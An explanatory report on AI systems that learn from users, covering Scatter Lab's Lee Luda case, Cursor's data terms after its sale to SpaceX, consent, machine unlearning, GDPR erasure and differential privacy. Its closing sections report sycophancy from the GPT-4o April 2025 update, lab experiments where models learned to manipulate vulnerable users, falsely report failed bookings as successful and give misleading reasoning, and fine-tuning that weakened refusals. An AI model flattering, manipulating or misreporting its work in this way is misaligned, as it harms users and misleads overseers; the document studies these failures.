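The best-known case of private messages turning up in a chatbot comes from South Korea. Scatter Lab, a start-up, ran an app called Science of Love. Users uploaded their conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging service, and the app estimated how much the other person liked them. In December 2020 the company released Lee Luda, a chatbot built from those conversations and given the persona of a 20-year-old student. Luda attracted hundreds of thousands of users. It also produced hostile remarks about lesbians and other minorities, and users noticed what looked like real names and addresses in its replies. Scatter Lab took it offline in January 2021, about three weeks after launch.

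South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced its findings that April. Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people to train Luda, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. It had also stored about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties. Luda answered by picking one of these, so a stranger could receive a sentence that a woman had written to her boyfriend.

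The company's privacy policy listed the development of new services among the uses of the data, and users accepted the policy when they logged in. The Commission decided that this wasn't enough, because a person who uploads messages to learn about a relationship can't reasonably foresee that a company will use them to build a chatbot. The Commission also found that Scatter Lab had collected information about roughly 200,000 children under 14 without a guardian's consent, and had posted some of the messages on GitHub. The penalties totaled 103.3 million won, then about $93,000.

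All of this training happened before release, and the findings did not depend on Luda changing as people talked to it. The case still matters for learning loops because the stated purpose, "developing new services", is about as vague as "improving our models". It also illustrates the bystander problem, because every conversation had two sides and only one person had chosen to upload it. A Korean decision doesn't bind regulators elsewhere, and a $93,000 penalty is unlikely to deter a large company. But the Commission considered what users could have expected, which is a harder test to meet than whether the words appear somewhere in the terms.

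### When the company changes hands

A company's purpose for using people's data can also change if it gets a new owner, as Cursor did when SpaceX bought it in August 2026. Semafor reported a price of $60 billion and expected Cursor's large stock of data to help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

SpaceX's AI business had benefited from that data even before the sale closed. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, published in July, describes a model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained together on trillions of tokens of Cursor data covering a wide range of users' interactions with code and tools. The two companies intended the model for finance and legal work as well as programming. They used the data to train a named release rather than to update a model in real time.

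Yet Slack's *Cursor*, the product's listing in Slack's app directory, said that if users left Privacy Mode off, Cursor might store limited code and usage data to improve its own features, but promised this was "never for third-party training". SpaceXAI was a separate company at the time of the joint training.

Cursor could answer that a model isn't a third party's if Cursor helped build it and released it itself. The companies also haven't disclosed exactly what the tokens contained. The blogger onyxdigital notes in *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving* that they could be public code, prompts, records of editor actions or some mixture. So the joint training doesn't prove that Cursor broke its word, but a programmer who read the Slack listing would hardly have guessed that her sessions might help train Grok.

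Cursor's sale to SpaceX made it simpler for Cursor to share personal data. Its privacy policy lets it transfer this data in an acquisition and share it with affiliates (companies under common control). SpaceX became an affiliate when the deal closed, without any action by users, and Cursor didn't mention user data when it announced the sale. Cursor treats continued use as acceptance of any changes to the policy.

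A few weeks later, on 1 October, Cursor removed an explicit statement that it doesn't sell or share personal data for targeted advertising, according to *Affiliate Personal Data Sharing*, a record from ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms. The removal doesn't prove that Cursor's practice changed. Users who had switched on Privacy Mode also kept its protection, since ConductAtlas found those terms still in place on 9 September.

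Programmers had some reason to care who the new owner was. In July, a security researcher reported that SpaceXAI's own coding tool was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required. The company then promised to delete all user data uploaded by then, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports an internal inquiry at Cursor around the same time, though an inquiry isn't evidence that the data reached SpaceX. A few days after the sale, Constantin's *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (2026) reported that Cursor had switched on its new code-hosting service for paid plans without publishing data terms for it.

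People who share data consider who will hold it. But contracts routinely pass to buyers, and users don't want to be asked for consent again every time a holding company reorganises. A reasonable rule would be to ask again when the new owner wants to use the data for something new. Training a general model on the habits of code-editor users seems like such a use.

### Should companies have to ask?

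Companies defend opt-out defaults by pointing to the shared benefit. GitHub argues that interaction data will improve Copilot for all its users, and reports that suggestions became more acceptable to programmers after it trained on data from Microsoft employees. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone". The argument has some merit, since each person contributes very little, everyone gets the better model, and if only enthusiasts volunteered, the model would learn the habits of enthusiasts. Microsoft makes that last point about regional languages and cultures.

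King and colleagues reply that most people never change a default, so the number who leave it alone tells us little about how many agree. They think OpenAI's label uses guilt to influence people. The companies' treatment of business customers is even harder to defend. If everyone who benefits ought to contribute, so should a bank with ten thousand Copilot licences, yet GitHub exempts it. Companies could reasonably answer that businesses have trade secrets to protect, but individuals also have secrets, and they have no purchasing department to negotiate for them. The shared benefit is a good reason to ask people for their data, and Anthropic's pop-up shows that a company can ask all its users, though Anthropic could have done so without selecting an answer in advance.

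European law can allow companies to train on people's data without asking for consent. King and colleagues found that every company in their study that referred to the GDPR relied on "legitimate interest". To use this basis, a company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's rights and freedoms don't outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that AI developers can rely on this basis in some cases, depending partly on what people could reasonably expect. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts.

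Training on private chats is harder to justify than training on public posts. Cursor could argue that it needs real sessions because nobody can simulate a programmer well, and a programmer might well expect a code editor to record which suggestions she keeps. But a person who describes her symptoms to a chatbot probably doesn't expect to be training it. The GDPR also requires an additional legal ground for using health information, so legitimate interest alone is not enough.

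This test lets the company itself weigh its business interest against people's rights, and people can't object to a use they haven't noticed. Defenders can reply that consent pop-ups put the work on the user, whereas this test makes the company justify itself to a regulator who can disagree. King and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, which collected images of people's faces without permission and failed to persuade European regulators that its business interest outweighed those people's rights. But this safeguard depends on regulators checking what companies do, and they would have a lot to check if a model changed several times a day.

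Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum doubt that better notices could ever fix the problems with consent. *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014) describes a paradox in which a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, and one that includes them is too long to read. It also describes a "tyranny of the minority", in which a company learns from the few who agree and applies what it learned to everyone else. Composer closely fits this description, because a programmer who turned on Privacy Mode protected her own data but still got a model shaped by other people's behaviour, and her refusal did not change how the model responded to her.

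Barocas and Nissenbaum would rely less on consent and ask whether a flow of information suits the setting it came from. Patients expect a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, for example, but not to an employer. Critics can fairly ask who decides what suits a chatbot, since chatbots are only a few years old and people use them for both legal advice and comfort. Removing consent could also leave users with no control, when even an imperfect opt-out gives them some. But Barocas and Nissenbaum don't propose abolishing it. A patient's consent to surgery is meaningful because medicine already has licensing, professional duties and rules about what a surgeon may offer. They want comparable limits on the use of data, so that consent only has to settle the choices that remain.

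Some critics care less about permission than about pay. Rebecca Sweetman, on a University of Ottawa page about the harms of language models, calls thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "unpaid crowdsourced labor". She offers little argument for this, but Cursor's history provides a stronger one. Composer improved by learning from what programmers accepted and rejected, their data helped to train Grok 4.5, and SpaceX then paid $60 billion for the company. Those programmers received none of the money, though they did get a better editor.

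It seems odd to call pressing the Tab key labour. The programmer presses it because she wants the code, and would do so even if nobody were recording. Rating a reply is closer to work, because the effort mainly helps someone else. Someone who holds Sweetman's view could answer that a by-product can still be valuable, just as sawmills sell their sawdust. That argument supports sharing the profits, perhaps through lower prices. It doesn't settle whether the training was acceptable, since people could be paid for data they never agreed to give, or agree to give it for too little in return.

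The most practical proposal for fixing the consent problem comes from medicine. Biobanks also have to ask for consent to unknown future uses, because they store blood and tissue for research that nobody has planned yet. Under dynamic consent, which Jane Kaye and colleagues set out in 2015, donors can use a web page to see new studies and change their permissions. *Adaptive Consent in Crisis AI*, by Javed, Mussiraliyeva and colleagues, applies a similar idea to AI systems that keep retraining on health and emergency data. Each record has a tag that lists the purposes its owner has allowed, for how long, and whether they include training. When a training run starts, software leaves out records whose tags don't permit training and logs the ones it uses. The design is for crisis services and has not been tested on a chatbot. The paper claims that it could reduce the risk of misuse by up to 40%,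 but reports no experiment to support the figure.

Asking users to approve every update would not work. With one training round every five hours, Composer's users would get about 1,750 requests a year, and they would soon click "yes" to all of them. Some bioethicists raise a related objection to constant requests from biobanks, which they say shift responsibility from ethics committees to donors. But the tags make most requests unnecessary. A programmer could agree once to training that improves code completion, and software could check that permission at every round. Cursor would need to ask her again only when something important changed, such as a sale or a plan to train Grok.

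Bystanders would still have no tag, since they have no account. If the programmer changed her mind, the new tag would keep her records out of the next run but wouldn't undo the last one. Javed and colleagues acknowledge that once several versions of a model have absorbed a record, removing it could require retraining the model and rebuilding its search indexes.

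## Can what a model learned from one person be traced and removed?

What a model learned from one person can be traced and removed only in part. A company with good records can find out which versions of a model were trained on that person's data, and it can delete a stored memory much as it would delete a file. But once the data has changed the model's weights, the only dependable way to remove its influence is to train again without it. If the model keeps learning from its users, even retraining leaves some of that influence in place, because later users were reacting to a model that had already learned from that person.

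People want removal for different reasons. Some fear that the model will repeat something private. Others no longer want to help build the product. A programmer might feel this way if she learned that her sessions could train Grok. A filter that stops the model from printing her phone number would resolve the privacy concern but would not remove her contribution to the product.

### What a provenance record would hold

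Provenance is the record of where training data came from, what terms covered it, and which model versions it affected. Suppose a programmer rejects one of Composer's edits. To trace that event, Cursor would need to know whose session it was, when it happened, and which terms and privacy setting applied then, since both can change. It would also need to know which checkpoint wrote the edit, what reward Cursor calculated from the rejection, and which version of the reward formula it used, since Cursor has revised the formula before. Finally, it would need to identify the first checkpoint trained on the event and every checkpoint descended from that one.

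Much of the work of tracing and removing data is ordinary record-keeping. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI systems that process personal data, advises engineers to keep versions so that they can trace what changed after an automated update, and to log what data they deleted, when, and who authorised it. A learning loop makes this harder because there is so much more to record. The record that lets Cursor find a programmer's data is also itself data about her, but if Cursor deletes it too soon, it can no longer tell which checkpoints it still has to deal with.

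Even a perfect record would show only which checkpoints were trained on her rejection, not what the rejection changed. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why that change is so difficult to determine. Methods for estimating one example's effect on a model need a great deal of computation, and nobody knew how to extend them to the weights of a complex network. Each update also starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so all later updates implicitly depend on the example.

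### Deleting a note and removing an influence

If an assistant has saved a note about a user's nut allergy, the company can delete the note and later sessions won't load it. The company also has to find any copies in backups and logs, and any other notes the assistant wrote by summarising the first. This is tedious, but each copy is text stored in a specific place. Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares deleting a harmful document to fixing a reference, and removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights to brain surgery.

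*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals of unlearning that people often confuse. Removal eliminates the influence of certain training data on the weights. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, through extra training or a filter around the model, and may leave that influence in place.

Removing someone's data doesn't guarantee that a model won't reveal the same information either. A model that never trained on a particular phone number might still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A model might also work out a patient's illness from details in a prompt and what it learned about similar people, even if the developer has removed all of her records.

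Private weights make removal much easier. If each customer has a separate LoRA layer and the base model never trains on customers' data, the developer can remove everything the system learned from one customer by deleting that customer's layer. But this design gives up shared learning, the benefit companies cite when they defend training on users' data by default.

### How one user's text could reach another

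A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it almost word for word when given the beginning. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested for this in the laboratory, on the same kind of task that Tab performs. They gave a model the first part of a training example and compared its output with the rest. They counted the example as memorised if the differences came to no more than 10% of the text and a control model that hadn't trained on these examples failed the same test. The control rules out easy guesses, such as closing a bracket.

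The experiment used a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters and about 6,500 synthetic Python examples, some containing invented file paths with people's names. When the main model trained directly on the examples, it memorised 17.6% of the ordinary ones and reproduced the personal file paths half the time. When the examples trained only a reward model (a separate model that scores outputs), and the main model learned from its scores, those figures fell to 0.9% and zero. Each score is a single number, so it carries very little of the original text. The main model also memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts it practised on, even after 70 passes through them.

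Another popular technique trains directly on people's preferences, without a reward model. Two other Google models trained this way memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the ordinary examples, but only 0.6% of those with file paths. So a developer's choice of training method can matter more for privacy than the kind of feedback it collects.

This is fairly reassuring about Tab and Composer, which learn by reinforcement. But a rewarded suggestion can itself contain a user's text. If Tab copies a password from elsewhere in a file and the programmer accepts the suggestion, training makes the model slightly more likely to output that password. Pappu and colleagues left out examples whose answers largely repeated the prompt, so their low figures are weak evidence about cases like this.

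Later training doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorised, and can even make it easier to extract. Of 319 examples that a model had memorised before reinforcement learning, between 43% and 47% were still memorised afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement on unrelated, harmless facts revealed more of the personal information they had memorised earlier. Extraction of decoy details stayed flat, so the models were apparently recalling more and not just guessing more.

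*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) reports a related effect, in which some email addresses that researchers couldn't extract from one checkpoint became extractable after the model trained on more text that resembled them. A developer could test one checkpoint, find no leak, and five hours later release another that leaks. All these experiments took place in laboratories, so they don't measure how often a product that trains on live use would leak one customer's text to another.

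### Training again without the data

The surest way to remove a record's influence is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models, some more probable than others. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define unlearning as successful if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the record. Comparing two models' weights can't show whether unlearning succeeded, since the weights may differ even when the training data was identical.

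Retraining a large model for every deletion request would cost far too much, so Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper method with the same guarantee. The developer divides the training data into shards, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. Each person's data goes into only one shard, so a deletion affects only one model. The developer also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves the weights before each slice, so retraining can start from the last save before the deleted record.

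With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images, the method was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained model reduced that loss considerably. Sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many deletion requests as shards, and a popular product could quickly receive that many.

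These were image and data classifiers. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can apply such a method to a language model that has already been trained without it. A learning loop would also stop the shards from being independent. Users see the combined model, so a person whose data belongs to one shard is reacting to suggestions that all the other shards helped to shape.

### Replaying 144 checkpoints

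In a hypothetical example, a coding model produces a new checkpoint every five hours. On 1 June it first trains on a programmer's sessions, and 30 days later she withdraws her data. By then the company has built 144 checkpoints (30 × 24 / 5) on that data.

The company saved the last checkpoint from before her data arrived, so it could go back to that one and replay all 144 updates without her. Let θₖ be the weights after update k, and let Dₖ be the log of how users responded to the previous checkpoint, θₖ₋₁. If U is the training procedure, the original history was

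θₖ = U(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ).

The replay starts from the same saved weights and runs

θ′ₖ = U(θ′ₖ₋₁, Dₖ without her records).

But if the company had never used her data, everyone else would have responded to θ′ₖ₋₁ instead of θₖ₋₁ and produced a different log. That log doesn't exist, because those sessions never took place.

For example, her rejections might have taught the model to propose shorter edits, and the next day another programmer might have accepted a short edit that he would not otherwise have seen. His acceptance is his own data, so it stays in the replay, and the model still learns indirectly from her rejections. The replay also trains one model on people's responses to another. Such logs are a poor guide for training, which is why Cursor trains so quickly. The resulting difference in the model is probably tiny when one programmer among many thousands withdraws, but it could be large if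 a tenth of the users withdrew after a takeover.

Someone who asks a company to remove what its model learned from her can't reasonably demand that it also undo what other people did as a result. A teacher who leaves a school can't take back what her pupils have since taught each other. But these indirect effects can still give away private information. Chourasia and Shah (2022) prove this in *Forget Unlearning* for deletion requests that depend on a published model. Here the training data depends on the model instead, but the mechanism is similar.

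In a simplified version of their example, the model is just the sum of the numbers in a database. The database contains −2, 2 and one person's secret number, which is either −1 or 1, so the published sum equals the secret number. Suppose people react to a negative sum by deleting all the negative numbers, and to a positive sum by deleting all the positive ones. If the secret was −1, only 2 remains, and if it was 1, only −2 remains. Anyone who knows how people react can work out the secret from the new sum, even though the secret number was deleted and the company recalculated the sum exactly.

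*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) reported that unlearning methods with perfect guarantees for ordinary deletion requests fail when the requests depend on what the provider has made public.

A company could limit the problem by scheduling full retraining. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* describes organisations that rebuild a model monthly or yearly and make small updates in between. If each rebuild left out all withdrawn records, the programmer would know by what date her data would be gone. Other people's reactions to it would still remain in the logs.

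### Does removed content stay removed?

Most developers will want a cheaper method than retraining, such as approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights so that the model behaves roughly as if it had never trained on certain data. This is commonly done by training the model to do worse on the unwanted material while keeping its performance on everything else. Testers then usually prompt the model to see whether it still produces the material.

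Knowledge removed from a model often comes back when the model is compressed. Developers commonly compress models by rounding their weights, which is called quantization, so that they run on cheaper hardware. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gives figures for MUSE-News, a standard test in which models have to forget news articles. On average, the models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the articles before compression and about 54% after it. Rounding changes every weight slightly, which can be enough to undo the forgetting.

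*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which testers recovered forgotten material by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language. It also examines relearning, in which further training on harmless text brings the material back. Relearning would be especially troublesome in a learning loop, because Composer would train on other people's sessions within hours of a removal, while a frozen model would get no further training.

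Some newer methods do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method whose models still reproduced little of the forgotten text after compression. The score for word-for-word recall rose by 4.69 points on news, to only 5.79, and hardly changed on books. The score for knowing what the text said rose by 9.43 points on news, to 28.80, and fell on books. So the exact wording mostly did not return, but some of the information in the news articles did. This would matter more to a patient worried about her diagnosis than to a programmer worried about a password, which is useful only if reproduced exactly.

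*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared many methods and found that the damage from compression depends on the method and the test. Removal of specific content, which is what a person requests when she asks a company to forget her, was much less stable than removal of hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. On present evidence, a company that uses approximate unlearning can truthfully tell her that the model is now less likely to repeat her data, but not that her data no longer affects it.

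### What regulators can order

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for instance when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data. A company typically has about a month to comply, which is long enough to build another 144 checkpoints in the illustration above. The right clearly covers stored notes and session logs. Researchers often assume that it covers trained models too, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still open to debate.

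Much depends on whether the weights contain personal data. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, accepts that a model's weights can "absorb" personal data even though nobody could read it there. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if people have an insignificant chance of getting anyone's training data out of it, whether by examining the weights or by asking it questions. National regulators have to judge this case by case, and passing a test for one kind of attack is evidence only that the model resists that kind. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation.

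For models that adapt to what people type, the EDPB suggests that regulators consider whether users knew, and whether their data changed the service only for them or for all customers. It also lists voluntary safeguards. A company could let people report that a model has repeated their data, so that it can try to make the model unlearn it. It could also wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object. That delay is sensible for yearly releases, but it conflicts with Cursor's method, which works because the data is only hours old.

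If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to erase part of the dataset. Where partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. They may consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining.

The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial recognition models built from its users' photos. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in a 2022 settlement to delete algorithms derived from children's data. These orders respond to a company's alleged wrongdoing, so they don't give individual users a right to have their own data's influence removed from a model.

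In a learning loop, such an order could cover every checkpoint derived from the wrongly obtained data, including the one in use. A company with good provenance records could show when the model first learned from that data and return to the checkpoint before it. Without those records, the company might have to give up the whole model, so it has a strong commercial reason to keep them.

### Is one person's influence too small to matter?

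A company can object that removing one programmer's influence isn't worth the effort, because Composer learns from so many people at once that the difference would not be noticeable. This is a reasonable answer to someone who merely regrets having helped, since she probably changed the model very little.

Averaging across many people's data is a poor answer to someone worried about privacy. A model can average out thousands of opinions about indentation, but it can't do that with a password that appears in only one person's files. The EDPB's test requires the risk to be insignificant for "any data subject", so a model that is safe for nearly everyone could still fail by revealing one person's address.

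Differential privacy turns the company's objection into a promise that mathematicians can check. The developer limits how far any one record can move the weights and adds random noise to each update. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure. M is differentially private if, for every set O of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ,

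and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including someone's record can make any given outcome at most about 10.5% more likely.

This guarantee also covers the indirect effects that a replay can't remove, because other users can react only to what the model reveals about her, and differential privacy already limits that. Chourasia and Shah prove that when people's requests depend on published models, a company can't protect deleted records unless it also protects the ones that remain. They propose combining differential privacy with deletion.

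Differential privacy can't replace deletion, however. Bourtoule and colleagues observe that it keeps each record's contribution small but never makes it zero, because a model that took nothing from any record couldn't learn. It also doesn't stop a model from inferring a patient's illness from other people's data. A guarantee that covers one record may not cover a person who supplied a thousand, or a password that appears in five coworkers' files. The noise also usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

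Repeated updates weaken the promise further. The simplest rule is to add up the ε values of every update that uses the same person's data. If a programmer's sessions enter 60 updates in a month, each with an ε of 0.1, the total is 6. The promise is then very weak, because her data could make some outcomes about 400 times as likely (e⁶ ≈ 403). More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with every update that uses her data. A company could set a lifetime limit for each person and stop training on their sessions once they reached it, but the heaviest users, who supply the most feedback, would reach it first.

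## How does learning from users change a model's behaviour?

Learning from users can make a model more agreeable, less cautious or just odd, even when nobody asked for it. This counts as drift when the model's behaviour moves gradually away from a stated reference point, such as the version the developer tested. Apart from Composer's reward hacks, the well-documented cases in live products come from periodic updates. Researchers have produced more alarming cases in laboratories, mostly with small or older models.

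### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Users who notice drift often say that the model has got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and initially reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that all the numbers in that test were prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so a test of non-primes would have shown a large improvement. Neither version could really tell whether a number was prime. The June version also seemed worse at programming, largely because it added formatting marks around its code and the test counted these as errors.

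So GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but these figures didn't show that it had lost an ability. The change could still matter to users, since software that relied on receiving plain code might stop working. Similarly, a model that stops refusing dangerous requests may be just as able to refuse them as before, so a test of its abilities would miss the change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of user approval changing a live product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, because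 a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them.

OpenAI's updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

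This can happen even if no reward is meant to encourage flattery. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own.) If the ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the two replies earn

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

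The two replies have equal total scores when the weight w is one third. When w is 0.3, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. When w is 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. A modest change in the weighting can reverse which reply training favours.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the experts' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

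The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had gone into the reward. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during the test too, so the test would favour a flattering model.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The statement also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

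The two accounts are good evidence that the update made the model sycophantic, but weaker evidence that the ratings were the cause. The update also added newer data and changed how the model used memory. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. It didn't publish an experiment that removed the ratings and kept everything else the same.

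GPT-4o wasn't learning in real time. This was a single update, and OpenAI could go back to the previous version. In the two days OpenAI spent watching the new version, a model updated every five hours, as Composer is, would have gone through about nine more updates. Each would have trained the model on the reactions of people it was already flattering.

### Learning which users to manipulate

OpenAI's model flattered users in general. In laboratory experiments, Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that training on user ratings can also teach a model to treat a few users badly and everyone else well (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

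The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already received safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave some of the conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model on those ratings and returned the new version to the simulated users, much as a company might with a live product.

Some simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they longed to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some asked whether they should try a risky activity like smoking, and some wanted the model to agree with their politics. Others asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error.

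When all the users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged violence and drug use, left out the dangers of a risky choice, and agreed with extreme political opinions. In the booking task, it told users that a failed booking had succeeded, or questioned whether they should travel at all. Users rated the model lower for admitting errors, so it stopped admitting them. The Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

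Many real users would give a therapy chatbot a bad rating for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups and gave each user a short background. Most were independent people who rewarded sensible advice. The rest depended heavily on the chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging drug use. Even when this vulnerable group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage drug use among them while still giving the others appropriate advice. The model did this whether or not the background described a user as gullible.

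It may seem that the other 98% should have outvoted them. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else, and sensible advice earns the reverse. Encouraging everybody earns an average of

0.02(1) + 0.98(−1) = −0.96,

and advising everybody earns +0.96. But a model that can tell the groups apart earns +1 from both. The majority's ratings only teach it how to treat the majority. This simplified example leaves a gain of just 0.04 for singling out vulnerable people, yet training found a similar strategy in the experiment.

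A model has less opportunity to do this with paid raters, because it usually has no information about who will judge a reply. A user's messages contain plenty of clues about who they are, and stored memory can add more. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if developers train separate weights for each person.

### Why average scores hide the harm

Suppose a model gives harmful replies in 3% of conversations, whoever the user is. An update then reduces this to 1% for most people but raises it to 90% for a vulnerable 2%. The new average is

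0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 90% = 2.78%.

The average has improved, but the risk to a vulnerable person is now 30 times as high. In a service with 500 million weekly users, 2% would be 10 million people. Nobody has established what share of ChatGPT's users would respond in this way, so these figures only illustrate the possible scale.

Testing more conversations helps only if the test includes the right people. A random sample of 100 users has about a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A standard test may include no vulnerable users, because its questions come without any personal background.

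Williams and colleagues ran their models through existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Even models trained entirely on exploitable ratings often scored about the same as before training. The therapy model with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. To detect the change in behaviour, someone would have had to inspect conversations like those in the training data, which normally only the developer can do.

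The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the models' scores on the safety tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. The filter could recognise a false statement more easily than a discouraging remark about the weather in New York.

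When the researchers let the therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. This reasoning could easily mislead a developer who relied on it. But a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show how it reached an answer, so it isn't good evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

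The main weakness of the experiment is that none of the users were real. The researchers chose which users to make vulnerable and what those users would reward, and they admit that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic. They considered a trial with real people too costly and possibly unethical. Their argument requires only that some small group of users rewards harmful replies and that the model can identify these users from their messages. The GPT-4o episode makes the first assumption believable, but accounts of that episode don't show that the model targeted particular users.

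### New training can weaken refusals

A model can also lose some of its caution when nobody rewards it for harmful behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which usually refused dangerous requests, on harmless examples. Two of the datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain everyday instructions and suitable answers, and the third, LLaVA-Instruct, contains questions about pictures.

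The researchers then made 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's rules prohibit. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies with a grade of 5. One pass through the harmless data had these effects:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
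| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply to about 105 of the 330 requests, up from 18. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the replies more harmful, but extra passes through the data didn't necessarily.

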